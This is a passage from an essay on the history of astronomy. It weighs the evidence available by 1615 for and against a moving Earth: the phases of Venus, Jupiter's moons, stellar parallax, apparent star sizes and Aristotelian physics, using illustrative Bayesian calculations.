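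Crupi's preferred answer is that the traditional view is wrong. The physicist and historian Lucio Russo has argued that later Greek astronomers, including Hipparchus, the greatest of them before Ptolemy, took up heliocentrism and developed it. Almost no astronomical writing survives from the period, so Russo looks for traces in authors who were not astronomers. The Roman philosopher Seneca, for instance, reports people who hold that the planets only appear to turn back, just as a ship under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that Russo's position is far from the mainstream. To explain why Ptolemy did not take up the theory, Russo argues that scientific work had broken off for a long time before Ptolemy, who lacked the best of the earlier writings.

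Another historian, Christián Carman, denies that Aristarchus and Copernicus held the same theory. On his account, ancient heliocentrism lacked the advantages of Copernicus's system, so the Greeks could not have ignored an argument based on them.

The puzzle may have a simpler answer that requires no new history. A theory can explain the planets better than its rivals and still be weaker on the evidence as a whole. Ptolemy argued that if the Earth turned eastward, clouds and thrown objects would always fall behind it, and nobody would ever see them moving east. A Greek astronomer who found this convincing could admit that Aristarchus explained the planets more neatly and still reject his theory, and so could an astronomer in 1615.

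## What did the telescope settle by 1613?

Before the telescope, astronomers could measure a planet's direction but not its shape, and the three systems agree about direction. Through a telescope, Venus is a small disc that changes in shape and size, and the shape it has at each size depends on where it is relative to the Sun.

### Why Venus cannot look full if it stays below the Sun

Suppose that Venus is a dark globe that reflects sunlight, as the Moon does. The Sun always lights half of it. How much of the lit half faces the Earth depends on the angle $\alpha$ at Venus between the direction of the Sun and the direction of the Earth. The lit fraction of the disc is

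$$k=\frac{1+\cos\alpha}{2}.$$

Venus looks full when $\alpha$ is 0 degrees and half lit when $\alpha$ is 90 degrees. At larger angles it is a crescent, until it goes dark at 180 degrees.

In the standard Ptolemaic arrangement, Venus's whole epicycle lies between the Earth and the Sun, with its centre on the line that joins them. By a theorem in Euclid, $\alpha$, the angle at Venus between the Sun and the Earth, is exactly 90 degrees on a circle with this line as its diameter, and larger inside it. The epicycle fits inside that circle, so Venus should always be less than half lit. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* describes the best possible view as a slender sickle, but the crescent could be somewhat fatter. If the centre of the epicycle is halfway to the Sun, up to 34% of the disc is lit. Moving the epicycle closer to the Sun raises the figure but never brings it to half. An astronomer could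 instead put the whole epicycle beyond the Sun, but then Venus would always be more than half lit.

In both Copernicus's and Tycho's systems, Venus is full when it passes behind the Sun and dark when it passes in front. The two systems agree about distances as well as directions, so they predict the same phases.

In all three systems, Venus is about six times as far away at its farthest as at its nearest, so it should look about six times as wide at its nearest. The change in size therefore does not distinguish between the systems. They differ over how much of the disc is lit at each size.

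Blåsjö (2021), in *Galileo could have simulated his early data on the phases of Venus*, laid out the orbits of Venus and the Earth in an empty parking lot, at 4.34 and 6 metres from the Sun. He took Venus to be exactly half lit on 18 December 1610. The figures below use the same proportions and date, with the Ptolemaic epicycle centred halfway between the Earth and the Sun. The widths are modern values in arcseconds (60 to a minute of arc). The full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide.

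| Date | Width of Venus | Lit, Copernicus and Tycho | Lit, Ptolemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 1610 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 October 1610 | 13 | 80% | 34% |
| 18 December 1610 | 24 | 50% | 28% |
| 30 December 1610 | 28 | 43% | 26% |
| 29 January 1611 | 44 | 20% | 13% |
| End of February 1611 | 60 | 0% | 0% |

A crescent Venus in January is weak evidence, because every system allows it. The decisive observation is that Venus was small and well over half lit in the autumn.

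Nobody could see Venus's phases or its changes in apparent size without a telescope. Even at its widest, Venus looks only about as wide as the finest detail a sharp eye can make out, and glare hides its true size. In simulated views in *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021), Venus looks much larger relative to the Moon to the naked eye than through a telescope. In his foreword to Copernicus's book, Osiander had pointed out that Venus ought to look more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and that nobody had ever seen it do so. The telescope removed this objection and also that of the missing phases, which Finocchiaro lists among the astronomical objections to a moving Earth.

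Copernicus did not predict in his book that people with better eyesight would see the phases of Venus. That is a popular story, which Rosen (1965) traces through the nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy to an old textbook of optics. But Galileo's former student Castelli wrote to him on 5 December 1610 that a telescope ought to be able to confirm the Copernican hypothesis by showing the phases.

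### What Galileo saw, and when

Six days later Galileo sent an anagram to Prague for Kepler to solve. He said it concealed a strong argument for the Copernican system. On 1 January 1611 he sent the solution, "The mother of loves imitates the shapes of Cynthia," which means that Venus has phases like the Moon's.

Galileo wrote that he had begun watching Venus about three months earlier, when it was round and very small. It grew, and as it neared its greatest angle from the Sun, it began to lose its roundness on the side away from the Sun. Within a few days it was a semicircle, and it kept that shape for some time before becoming a crescent as it moved back towards the Sun. He estimated that it was now about five times as wide as when it first appeared in the evening sky. This was too high, because its width had grown only about twofold since the start of October and about threefold since May.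 But he was right that Venus grew as its lit part shrank, and that it would return as a thin crescent in the morning sky and slowly fill out.

The timing has made some historians suspicious. Galileo had left no record of the phases before Castelli's letter, which he may have received by 11 December. Richard Westfall argued in 1985 that Galileo took the idea from Castelli. Palmieri, in *Galileo Did Not Steal the Discovery of Venus’ Phases*, replies that Galileo described the uneven pace of the changes too accurately to have guessed it afterwards. Blåsjö answers Palmieri with a model he made in a parking lot. He covered half of a white lamp in black, photographed it from points representing the Earth's successive positions, and got the uneven pace right without advanced mathematics. Galileo could have done the same in a few hours, though Blåsjö adds that this does not show that he did.

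The dispute bears on Galileo's honesty but matters little for the evidence, because other people also observed Venus that autumn. Clavius, who had no wish to help Copernicus, wrote to the Augsburg scholar Mark Welser on 29 January 1611 that Venus had appeared almost full three months before and had then become horned like the Moon (letter in Clavius's *Corrispondenza*, 1992). Venus could not appear almost full in the Ptolemaic arrangement.

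The findings also reached print quickly. Kepler printed Galileo's letters about Venus in 1611, in the preface to a book on optics. University of Oxford's *Galileo's most decisive telescopic observation* dates the findings' publication later, to Galileo's *Letters on Sunspots* of 1613.

### Could anyone trust the instrument?

In the spring of 1610 it was reasonable to doubt Galileo's reports, because most telescopes were too poor to show what he described and even a good one could produce false images. Stars, for instance, appear in a small telescope as discs. The instrument alone creates these discs, and they misled nearly everyone about the stars' true sizes. *A Sharper Image* (2020) describes the debate over whether Jupiter's moons were real objects or optical illusions, and estimates how much Galileo's telescopes of 1610 blurred the view. A moon closer to Jupiter's edge than about two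 and a half times the planet's radius would have been lost in the blur. Better lenses soon eased these doubts.

Galileo was partly responsible for the delay. *Replication or Monopoly* argues that he feared competitors more than disbelief. He kept powerful telescopes from other astronomers and withheld instructions for building them, so that nobody else could make the next discovery.

The most important check came from the Jesuit mathematicians of the Collegio Romano. Ledvoňová (2016) reconstructs the episode in *Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já*. Their first telescope, built by Paolo Lembo, did not show Jupiter's moons. In September 1610 Galileo advised Clavius to fix the instrument firmly, because even the observer's pulse and breathing could shake the moons out of view. In October Galileo's friend Cigoli passed on a rumour that Clavius was laughing at the moons and saying that someone would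 first have to build a spyglass that created them. In November the Jesuits noticed that Venus was changing in size and brightness, and at first blamed the telescope. By December they had two good telescopes and had seen Jupiter's moons themselves.

Clavius told Welser in a letter that he had long suspected the lens produced the moons, but that he and his colleagues had now seen them many times, in the evening and in the morning. Welser, who had also been sceptical, accepted the discoveries on Clavius's word, so Welser's conversion is poor evidence for them.

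On 19 April 1611 Cardinal Bellarmine asked the Jesuit mathematicians whether five of the new discoveries were well founded or only apparent. Clavius, Christoph Grienberger, Odo van Maelcote and Lembo replied five days later:

- The telescope showed a great many new stars, though it was not certain that the Milky Way consisted entirely of them.
- Saturn looked oval, but they had not seen the three separate stars that Galileo reported.
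- Venus certainly waxed and waned like the Moon. They had seen it almost full in the evening sky, and it was now a crescent whose lit part was growing while its width shrank.
- The Moon looked very uneven, but Clavius thought it more probable that its surface was smooth and that its matter was denser in some parts than in others.
- Four stars moved very quickly around Jupiter, and they could not be fixed stars.

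The disagreements make the reply more convincing because they suggest that the Jesuits reported what they saw rather than deferring to Galileo. They were right to doubt him about Saturn, whose rings he had mistaken for two companion stars.

The Jesuit astronomers were more guarded about what Venus's phases meant. When Maelcote presented the discoveries at a reception for Galileo in May 1611, he did not say whether Venus circled the Sun. Coyne (2015), in *The Jesuits and Galileo*, quotes Clavius's remark of the same year that astronomers must now see how they can arrange the celestial orbs to save the phenomena. Clavius admitted a problem with the old arrangement but did not say what should replace it.

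This reply came a little over a year after Galileo's book. Afterwards, even opponents of Copernicus could treat the discoveries as ordinary facts. Graney (2019), in *How to make the Earth orbit the Sun in 1614*, describes a book by one of them, Johann Georg Locher, a student of the Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner. Locher reported the phases of Venus, the spots on the Sun and the companions of Saturn. He also proposed timing the passage of Jupiter's moons through its shadow to work out the planet's distance from the Sun, so he almost certainly accepted that the moons were real and not produced by flaws in a lens.

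### Jupiter's moons

Jupiter moves in every proposed planetary system, and it keeps four moons as it does so. This answered critics of Copernicus who found it odd that the Earth should circle the Sun while the Moon circled the Earth, some of whom doubted that a moving Earth could keep its Moon. Galileo made this argument in *Sidereus Nuncius* (March 1610). According to *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* (Kelly, 2026), he had planned to add that he thought the Copernican system was the closest to the truth, but he cut the remark before printing.

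Jupiter's moons answer the objection that a moving Earth could not keep its moon, and how strongly they favour Copernicus depends on how seriously a person had taken that objection. If the Earth moves, a moving body can certainly keep a moon, because the Earth has one. If the Earth is at rest, the question is open, and a follower of Tycho might have given a 70% chance that a moving body can keep a moon. Jupiter shows that it can, which for him favours Copernicus over Tycho by 1 to 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. For someone who had never seen a difficulty, the ratio is 1 to 1.

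In 1614, Simon Marius found that the motions of Jupiter's moons are regular relative to the Sun but not relative to the Earth. This suggests that Jupiter circles the Sun, which the phases of Venus cannot show. As Graney explains, the finding fits Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's, and Marius counted it in favour of Tycho's.

### Mountains and spots

Aristotle's followers believed that the heavens were perfect and unchanging, while everything below the Moon changed and decayed. Calling the Earth a planet therefore seemed to them to confuse two kinds of thing.

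Galileo's main evidence for mountains on the Moon was the way sunlight spreads across it. Bright points appear in the dark part, away from the lit edge, and grow until they join it, as they would if the rising Sun were catching the peaks first. Maelcote described the same sight in his speech of 1611, but he would not say whether the surface was rough or only varied in density. Lodovico delle Colombe, a Florentine philosopher, wrote to Clavius that month to defend a smooth Moon. He compared it to a large crystal ball with shapes of white enamel inside. From far away the clear crystal would be invisible, so the ball would look jagged even though its surface was smooth.

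An invisible layer like this is compatible with any appearance, so it deserves little credence. But even someone who fully accepted the Moon's mountains had learned only that a rough, Earth-like body can circle in the heavens. This makes it easier to believe that the Earth could do so too, but doesn't show that it does.

Scheiner suggested that the dark spots on the Sun were small bodies circling it, which would have left the Sun itself spotless. Galileo used geometry to argue against this in 1613. Two spots near the Sun's edge look close together because an observer sees the surface there at a slant. In one of his examples, the gap between two spots on the surface would look about seven times as wide once the Sun's rotation had carried them to the middle. If the spots floated above the surface by only a twentieth of the Sun's diameter, the gap would look little more than twice as wide. The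 spots behaved as if they were on the surface or very close to it. They also came and went, so even the Sun changed, and their motion showed that it turned on its axis about once a month.

The Sun's rotation makes a spinning Earth less strange, but sunspots did not yet provide an argument for the Earth's yearly motion. Galileo later argued for that motion from the way the curve of the spots' paths changes over the year. But Blåsjö notes that in the 1610s Galileo believed the paths were straight, and that he made the argument only after Scheiner had published detailed observations in 1630.

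These findings overlap as evidence, so they should not each count in full. Mountains on the Moon and sunspots both weaken the division between the Earth and the heavens, and someone who had already given up that division after the first discovery had little left to learn from the second.

### What the phases did to the odds

The phases of Venus are stronger evidence than all of this, because the phases Galileo and the Jesuits saw could not occur in the standard Ptolemaic arrangement. Galileo concluded in January 1611 that Venus and Mercury must circle the Sun, and that all the other planets do too. He was right about Venus, and Mercury was a reasonable guess by analogy. But the phases of Venus don't show whether Mars, Jupiter or Saturn circle the Sun. A determined follower of Ptolemy could accept that Venus and Mercury do, as in Martianus Capella's system, and keep everything else unchanged.

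Suppose, for illustration, that before the telescope a reader gave Ptolemy's system a 50% chance of being right, Tycho's 30% and Copernicus's 20%, with 5 points of Ptolemy's 50 going to this repaired version. Suppose also that if the standard Ptolemaic arrangement were true, there would still be a 1% chance of Venus looking as it did, because of an illusion or a peculiarity of the planet.

| Arrangement | Before | Chance of the phases | After |
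|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy, standard | 45% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Ptolemy, with Venus and Mercury circling the Sun | 5% | 1 | 9% |
| Tycho | 30% | 1 | 54% |
| Copernicus | 20% | 1 | 36% |

The phases of Venus all but eliminate the standard Ptolemaic arrangement, and the probability it loses goes to the other three in proportion to what they already had. Copernicus rises from 20% to 36%, so the phases do support the Earth's motion. They support Tycho just as much, so the odds between the two stay at 3 to 2 in Tycho's favour. *Galileo's Double Star* makes the same point without numbers, saying that the phases may have demolished Ptolemy's theory but were not direct evidence that the Earth moves.

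Even if both versions of Ptolemy's system fell to zero, Copernicus would reach only 40%.

How much the same discovery should have changed someone's mind also depended on what they already believed. An astronomer who had already given up on Ptolemy, and gave 5% to the standard arrangement, 57% to Tycho and 38% to Copernicus, would have raised Copernicus only to 40%. For him, the open question in 1613 was whether the Earth moved, and to answer it he had to look to the stars and to falling bodies.

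## Did the missing stellar parallax count against a moving Earth?

If the Earth circles the Sun, an astronomer in September is two Earth–Sun distances from where he was in March. He should then see a star in a slightly different direction, much as a tree shifts against the hills when a walker crosses the road. Tycho's system predicts no such shift, and nobody had seen one.

How much the missing parallax proves depends on how small a shift an astronomer could have noticed. In *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, Graney (2011) cites modern checks of Tycho's work, which show that he could place a star within a circle less than one arcminute across, about a thirtieth of the Moon's width. He could therefore reasonably claim that no star shifted by more than an arcminute over the year.

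A small shift means a distant star. Take the distance from the Earth to the Sun as one unit, so that the Earth's orbit is 2 units wide. If the whole width of the orbit shifts a star by less than an angle $p$, measured in radians, the star's distance $d$ must satisfy

$$d>\frac{2}{p}.$$

One arcminute is 0.000291 radians, so the star is more than about 6,900 units away. Saturn is less than 10 units from the Sun. In November 1589, Tycho wrote to Christoph Rothmann, a German astronomer who defended Copernicus, that if the Earth moved, the stars would have to be at least 700 times as far away as Saturn (letter quoted in Graney, 2023, *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?*). In Tycho's own system, the stars were just beyond Saturn, about 12 units away.

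### How surprising were such distant stars?

If Tycho was right that the Earth stands still, astronomers were certain to see no parallax. If the Earth moves, they would see none only if the stars were more than 6,900 times as far away as the Sun, so the probability of seeing none was whatever probability one would have given to such distances before anyone looked.

Nobody had measured that distance. One way to represent such ignorance is to treat every tenfold step as equally probable, so that a star is as likely to be between 10 and 100 units away as between 100 and 1,000. The range starts at 10 units, because the stars are beyond Saturn, but where it ends is a matter of judgement. With a greatest possible distance of $L$ units, the chance that a star is beyond Tycho's limit is

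$$\frac{\log(L/6{,}900)}{\log(L/10)}.$$

| Greatest distance considered | Chance of a star beyond the limit | Likelihood ratio for Tycho over Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 5% | 18 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 units | 43% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100,000,000 units | 59% | 1.7 to 1 |

The missing shift could be nearly decisive or weak evidence against a moving Earth, depending on how far away someone thought the stars were. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition put them directly outside Saturn's sphere, about 17 units away. Anyone who still trusted that arrangement would have taken the missing shift as close to proof that the Earth is at rest. But the arrangement depended on solid spheres packed together without gaps, which Tycho had given up. At the other extreme, Thomas Digges, who published parts of Copernicus's book in English in 1576, imagined the stars reaching upward "without end" (quoted in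 Graney, 2019, *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler*).

A parallax too small to see also had a precedent. Ptolemy had argued that the Earth is a mere point compared with the distance to the stars, because the stars look the same from every country. In 1543 Copernicus openly made a much bolder claim of the same kind, that the Earth's whole orbit is a mere point compared with that distance.

For an astronomer without a firm view about the size of the universe, the missing shift should therefore have lowered the odds that Copernicus was right, but only by a factor of two or three. Tycho had a better argument, which was that placing the stars far enough away to hide the shift created another problem.

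### Stars as wide as the Earth's orbit

To the naked eye, stars look like tiny discs, and the brighter ones look wider. Ptolemy put the brightest at about a fifteenth of the Moon's width, and astronomers used such figures for centuries to estimate the stars' actual sizes. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas accepted in a discussion of Genesis that many stars are larger than the Moon. Tycho's careful measurements ranged from 2 arcminutes for a typical first-magnitude star (the brightest class) down to 20 arcseconds for a sixth-magnitude star (the faintest class visible to the eye).

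The farther away a disc of a given apparent width is, the wider it must really be. Let $\theta$ be a star's apparent diameter. At distance $d$ its true width is $\theta d$. If the star is just far enough away to escape detection, the width of the Earth's orbit is $pd$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{width of the star}}{\text{width of the Earth's orbit}}=\frac{\theta}{p}.$$

The distance cancels out. The ratio $\theta/p$ is a minimum, because a star farther away than the limit requires would have a greater true width. Copernicus could explain the missing parallax by placing the stars farther away, but they would then have to be larger.

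If a star looks 1 arcminute wide and its parallax is at most 1 arcminute, it must be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit. Tycho gave this example to Rothmann, using stars of the third magnitude, and called the result absurd. The table compares the star widths implied by his measurements in the two systems.

| Star | Apparent width | True width in Tycho's system | Least true width if the Earth moves |
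|---|---|---|---|
| First magnitude | 2 arcminutes | 0.8 Suns | 440 Suns |
| Third magnitude | 1 arcminute 5 arcseconds | 0.4 Suns | 240 Suns |
| Sixth magnitude | 20 arcseconds | 0.13 Suns | 74 Suns |

The stars in Tycho's system are larger than the Moon and smaller than the Sun, so their sizes are within the range of the other heavenly bodies. In Copernicus's system, even the faintest visible star is far larger than the Sun, which makes the Sun the only small star.

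The telescope made the stars' discs look smaller, but the problem remained. Galileo later gave 5 arcseconds as the apparent width of a first-magnitude star. With a parallax at Tycho's limit of 60 arcseconds, such a star would be a twelfth as wide as the Earth's orbit. If the Sun looks 30 arcminutes wide, the orbit is about 229 Suns across, and the star is about 19 Suns wide. That is much less than 440, but it still makes the Sun unusually small.

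Galileo tried to reconcile the missing parallax with a moving Earth in his *Dialogue* of 1632. He supposed that a star of the sixth magnitude is as large as the Sun, and took its disc to be five-sixths of an arcsecond wide. The Sun looks 2,160 times wider, so the star would be 2,160 times as far away as the Sun. But at that distance the Earth's motion would shift the star's apparent position by about 3 arcminutes, which Tycho could hardly have missed. As *Galileo between Jesuits* recounts, Galileo then suggested that the stars might be up to twelve times farther away, which would also make them up to twelve times wider than the Sun.

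A telescope could in principle also detect a smaller parallax. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* argues that the telescope lowered the limit on parallax by about the same factor as it shrank the stars' apparent discs, which would leave the ratio $\theta/p$ almost unchanged. This matters little for 1615, because nobody had yet published a telescopic search for parallax, and Galileo made his first known measurements of star discs in 1617. A reader in 1615 had Tycho's numbers and a few remarks about how stars looked through a telescope.

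### Two books of 1614

One of those remarks came from Simon Marius, who wrote in 1614 that his telescope showed all the brighter stars as clearly round. Galileo had written in the *Sidereus Nuncius* that stars, unlike planets, show no round outline in the telescope and look like blazes of light. Some Copernicans took this as support, since very distant stars should not show a disc. Marius was surprised that Galileo had never seen the discs with such a good instrument (Graney and Grayson, 2010, *On the telescopic disks of stars*). He concluded that the stars are not as far away as the Copernican system required.

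Marius's conclusion does not follow from the discs alone, because a giant star far away and a small one nearby can look equally wide. He also needed some assumption about how large a star could be, but *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* (Graney, 2009) acknowledges that he did not explain his reasoning. Marius's observation still mattered because it meant that the telescope had not reduced the stars to points.

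Locher and his teacher Scheiner made the argument more fully in the same year. They wrote that the Earth's orbit must be imperceptibly small compared with the sphere of the stars, while even the smallest visible star takes up a perceptible part of that sphere. They concluded that every visible star must be larger than the Earth's orbit.

This is neat but slightly too strong. An astronomer may be better at seeing that a star has a disc than at noticing that it has moved, or vice versa. On Tycho's figures, a sixth-magnitude star 20 arcseconds wide need only be a third as wide as the Earth's orbit. The stars would still be enormous, so correcting the error does little to help Copernicus.

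Locher's book also shows how much weight the argument carried. An excerpt in Church Life Journal from one of Graney's books describes Locher's six main objections to Copernicus. The first was partly about Scripture, and Locher conceded that Copernicans could answer it adequately, if awkwardly. He thought they had a weaker answer to the second, which was about the size of the stars.

The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli later gave the argument its most careful form, in a 1651 book that rejected the Earth's motion. He and his colleague Francesco Maria Grimaldi drew discs of various sizes on paper, compared them with each star as seen through a telescope, and chose the best match. They set the scale by doing the same with Jupiter. Other observers using the same telescope chose the same discs. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney 2010) reproduces the measured diameters of 21 stars,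 from 18 arcseconds for Sirius to a little over 4 for faint Alcor.

The agreement was weaker evidence than Riccioli thought. A telescope that produces a false disc will produce the same one for every careful observer. Repeating the measurement guards against carelessness and bias, but not against an error built into the instrument.

### What the Copernicans answered

Some Copernicans accepted the giant stars. Rothmann asked Tycho what was so absurd about a star as large as the Earth's orbit. He wrote that a universe of any size would bear no proportion to an infinite Creator, and that a greater king deserves a larger palace. Digges had already described the heaven of the stars as the court of God, full of lights that surpass the Sun in size and quality.

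Tycho answered that God's works are in proportion to one another, whatever their proportion to God. His example was the human body as Albrecht Dürer had drawn it. Locher and Scheiner found the appeal to God's majesty laughable.

Both sides were partly right. Rothmann was right that "absurd" was too strong, because no law of nature known in 1615 limited the size of a star, and Tycho's sense of proportion was largely a matter of taste. But the appeal to God's power shows only that giant stars are possible, which was never in doubt. It gives no reason to expect one size of star more than another, and it supports a motionless Earth equally well, since God could as easily spin the whole heaven around it.

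Kepler gave a fuller reply in his 1606 book on the new star that had appeared two years earlier. Graney (2018), in *Of Mites and Men*, translates the chapter. Kepler proposed that Saturn's distance is the middle term of a proportion: the distance to the stars is to Saturn's distance as Saturn's distance is to the Sun's radius. In Earth radii, he took the Sun's radius as 6 and Saturn's distance as 14,320, which gives

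$$\frac{14{,}320^2}{6}\approx 34{,}000{,}000$$

for the stars. That is about 24,000 Earth–Sun distances, well beyond Tycho's limit. From there the radius of the Earth's orbit would look only 9 arcseconds wide, and Kepler observed that no astronomer could boast of measuring so small an angle.

Kepler openly acknowledged that this distance made Sirius larger than the entire planetary system. Seen from so far away, the whole orbit of Saturn would look 3 arcminutes wide, and he took Sirius to look 4 arcminutes wide. He answered that nature is full of such contrasts in size. A serpent mentioned by the Roman writer Pliny was 100,000 times as long as a mite, and the Earth's diameter is more than six million times a man's height.

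Kepler also replied that the speeds required by a motionless Earth were even harder to believe. If the heavens turned once a day, Saturn would have to travel more than two million German miles an hour, compared with 300 in Copernicus's system. He found it easier to believe in something vast at rest than in something small moving so fast.

This is a fair objection to Tycho but not to Ursus and Origanus, whose systems had a spinning Earth, so the stars could be small and stationary. Compared with their systems, one in which the Earth also orbits the Sun requires giant stars and does not further reduce the speed of the heavens.

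### Why the discs were false

The stars do not have to be giants, because the discs that Tycho, Marius and Riccioli saw were not the bodies of the stars. Light is a wave, and waves spread when they pass through an opening, which is called diffraction. Starlight enters a telescope through a round lens. At the centre of the image, waves from every part of the lens arrive in step and reinforce each other. Away from the centre they fall out of step, and at a certain distance they cancel. A point of light therefore produces a small bright disc with faint rings around it.

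The astronomer George Airy worked out the pattern in 1835. Its size depends only on the width of the lens and the wavelength of the light, and is the same for every star. But the disc fades towards its edge, and the eye can see more of it when the star is bright, so bright stars look wider. Airy calculated that through a lens of radius $a$ inches, a faint star seems to have a radius of about $1.17/a$ arcseconds and a bright one about $1.97/a$.

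Galileo used lenses with an opening of roughly 30 millimetres. For a lens that size, Airy's formulas give discs about 4 arcseconds wide for a faint star and 7 for a bright one. In 1617 Galileo measured the two stars that make up Mizar, in the Great Bear, at 4 and 6 arcseconds. He observed accurately, but his telescope produced the discs he measured. The larger discs seen without a telescope are also false, because the eye spreads out the light of a bright point.

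### Could anyone have suspected this by 1615?

An astronomer in 1615 could have doubted the discs for several reasons, even though nobody yet had a wave theory of light that could explain them.

Most obviously, the stars' discs shrank when seen through a telescope. A star that looked 2 arcminutes wide to Tycho's naked eye looked only a few arcseconds wide. If most of its apparent size was glare, perhaps the rest was too. Galileo later said that astronomers should have noticed the glare long before, because anyone can see that a star in twilight, or Venus in daylight, looks much smaller than it does at night.

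However, the telescope also reduced the planets' glare, and the discs that remained were real, since Venus showed phases and Jupiter's disc stayed the same from night to night. It was therefore reasonable to reply that the telescope had removed the stars' glare too and revealed their true bodies.

Kepler nearly found another reason to doubt the apparent sizes of the stars. In 1610 he calculated that 1,000 stars, each 1 arcminute wide, would together cover as much sky as the Sun. Yet sunlight coming through a pinhole outshines all the stars. He concluded that the stars are dull, and used this against Giordano Bruno, a philosopher who held that they are other suns. His conclusion was reasonable, because he had no independent reason to think that the stars are like the Sun. But the same comparison also implies that if the stars are as bright for their size as the Sun, their discs must be far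 smaller than they look.

The best test of a star's apparent width needed no new instrument, and an astronomer in 1615 could have made it if he had thought of it. The Moon drifts eastward against the stars by about half an arcsecond each second, and sometimes passes in front of one. A star 2 arcminutes wide should take more than three and a half minutes to disappear behind the Moon's edge, and a star 5 arcseconds wide about nine seconds. But stars vanish at once. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks observed this, but his observations were not printed until 1662.

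Some astronomers still believed that the discs of stars were real after published tests suggested otherwise. The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens reported in 1659 that a star shrinks to a point when the observer darkens the telescope with smoked glass. John Flamsteed, England's Astronomer Royal, still argued in 1702 that the discs were real and that the soot only made them look smaller. In 1717 the French astronomer Jacques Cassini gave Sirius a disc of 5 arcseconds. Edmond Halley replied in 1720 that this might be an "Optick Fallacy", and cited the sudden disappearance of stars behind the Moon.

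If experts still disagreed a century later, with much better evidence, nobody in 1615 could have been sure that the discs were false. It would also have been rash to be sure that they were real, because the telescope was only six years old and had already corrected the naked-eye figures by a factor of more than ten, and Galileo and Marius disagreed in print over whether it showed stars as discs at all. A credence between 10% and 40% that the discs were false seems fair.

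### When is an extra assumption legitimate?

Copernicus's defenders had to add an assumption to reconcile his theory with the missing parallax and the apparent size of the stars. They could say that the stars are very distant and either gigantic or surrounded by illusory discs that make them look larger than they are. Scientists often save good theories by adding assumptions in this way, even though it can look like cheating.

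In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. They kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look for it. In 1846 observers found Neptune there. Mercury's orbit also turned slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, this time close to the Sun. Nobody could confirm that it existed. Einstein's general relativity later gave the right figure for Mercury without a new planet.

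*Evidence and Elimination* (Costa 2025) applies Bayes' rule to both cases. It evaluates a theory together with its extra assumptions, by how probable the combination makes the evidence when averaged over everything the assumptions leave open. An assumption that fits the evidence only after precise adjustment gets little credit, because most of its possible versions would not have fit.

Whether the assumption was reasonable does not depend on how it turned out. Astronomers who expected to find a planet near Mercury were wrong, but their guess was sensible after the discovery of Neptune. It had some probability in advance, and they could test it. It deserved less belief as searches failed.

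The great distance of the stars partly meets this standard, since it was plausible in advance and a better instrument could in principle reveal the shift. A Copernican could answer every failed search by supposing that the stars were even farther away, but each failure would still count against a moving Earth because it ruled out some of the possible distances. If those distances run from 10 to 1,000,000 units and each tenfold range is equally probable, each tenfold improvement in the parallax limit rules out another 20 percentage points of the original probability.

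Giant stars are harder to defend, because they solved a problem for Copernicus but nobody had suggested a way to check that they exist. It was better to assume that the discs seen around stars were false, which could be tested by observing stars in twilight, through smoked glass and at the Moon's edge, whether or not the Earth moves. However, hardly any Copernican is known to have relied on this reply by 1615. Ingoli hinted at something like it in his essay of January 1616.

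### How much did the stars count?

The missing shift and the star sizes can be put together in one rough calculation. Tycho's system makes neither of them surprising, so count their probability on his system as 1. If the Earth moves, the stars must first be far enough away, which has a chance of 43% on the middle assumption in the first table. Then either the discs are false, with probability $r$, or they are real and the stars are giants. Let $g$ be the chance that real stars would be that large. The probability of the evidence if the Earth moves is then

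$$0.43\times\big(r+(1-r)g\big).$$

A reader who trusted the discs and found giant stars implausible might set both $r$ and $g$ at 10%, which gives 0.08 and favours Tycho by about 12 to 1. A reader who doubted the discs more and found giant stars less implausible might set $r$ at 40% and $g$ at 30%, which gives 0.25 and favours Tycho by 4 to 1. Someone who thought that no star could be more than 10,000 units away would replace 0.43 with 0.05. With the first reader's values for $r$ and $g$, that favours Tycho by about 100 to 1.

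These figures are illustrative, and the choice of $g$ is especially hard to defend, since nobody knew what a star was. But it is difficult to find reasonable values that bring the ratio close to 1. The stars were real evidence against the Earth's yearly motion in 1615, and they counted equally in favour of a system like Origanus's.

On the second reader's figures, assuming that the Earth moves raises the probability that the discs are false from 40% to 69%. A Copernican who was sure for other reasons that the Earth moves should therefore have suspected the discs and tested them by watching a star pass behind the Moon.

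## Could the physics of the day accommodate a moving Earth?

When told that the Earth moves, most educated people in 1615 would have thought of falling stones and cannonballs before star discs, because the physics they had learned at university seemed to rule out a moving Earth.

In the Aristotelian physics of the day, each kind of matter has a natural place. Earth and water are heavy and move straight down, towards the centre of the universe, while air and fire are light and move straight up. The heavens are made of another substance, the ether, which naturally moves in circles.

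On this account, the Earth is the ball that forms where heavy matter collects. If something pushed it away from the centre, it would fall back. Only a continual push could keep it moving in a circle, and nobody could say what would supply that push. Tycho put the Sun about 1,150 Earth radii away. At that distance, the yearly motion would move the Earth at about 1.5 kilometres a second, three times as fast as the daily spin moves a point on the equator.

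If Aristotle was right about heavy matter, the Earth does not circle the Sun. Someone who was 70% sure of his account could therefore give heliocentrism at most 30%, however well it explained the planets.

Aristotle's physics covered everything from falling stones to the stars, and it matched everyday experience, in which a cart stops when the horse stops pulling. No other theory in 1615 did as much. But it had failed some tests. Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin reported in 1586 that he and a friend had dropped two lead balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, from thirty feet and heard them land together. This result is a reason to be less sure of the theory as a whole, though it does not show that heavy matter has no natural place.

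Copernicans had another account of weight. Copernicus suggested that heaviness is a tendency of the parts of a body to gather into a globe, and that the Sun, the Moon and the planets have it too. Kepler wrote in 1609 that two stones placed near each other, and far from everything else, would come together like magnets. On either view, stones fall to the Earth wherever the Earth is. This removed one objection but did not explain what keeps the Earth moving.

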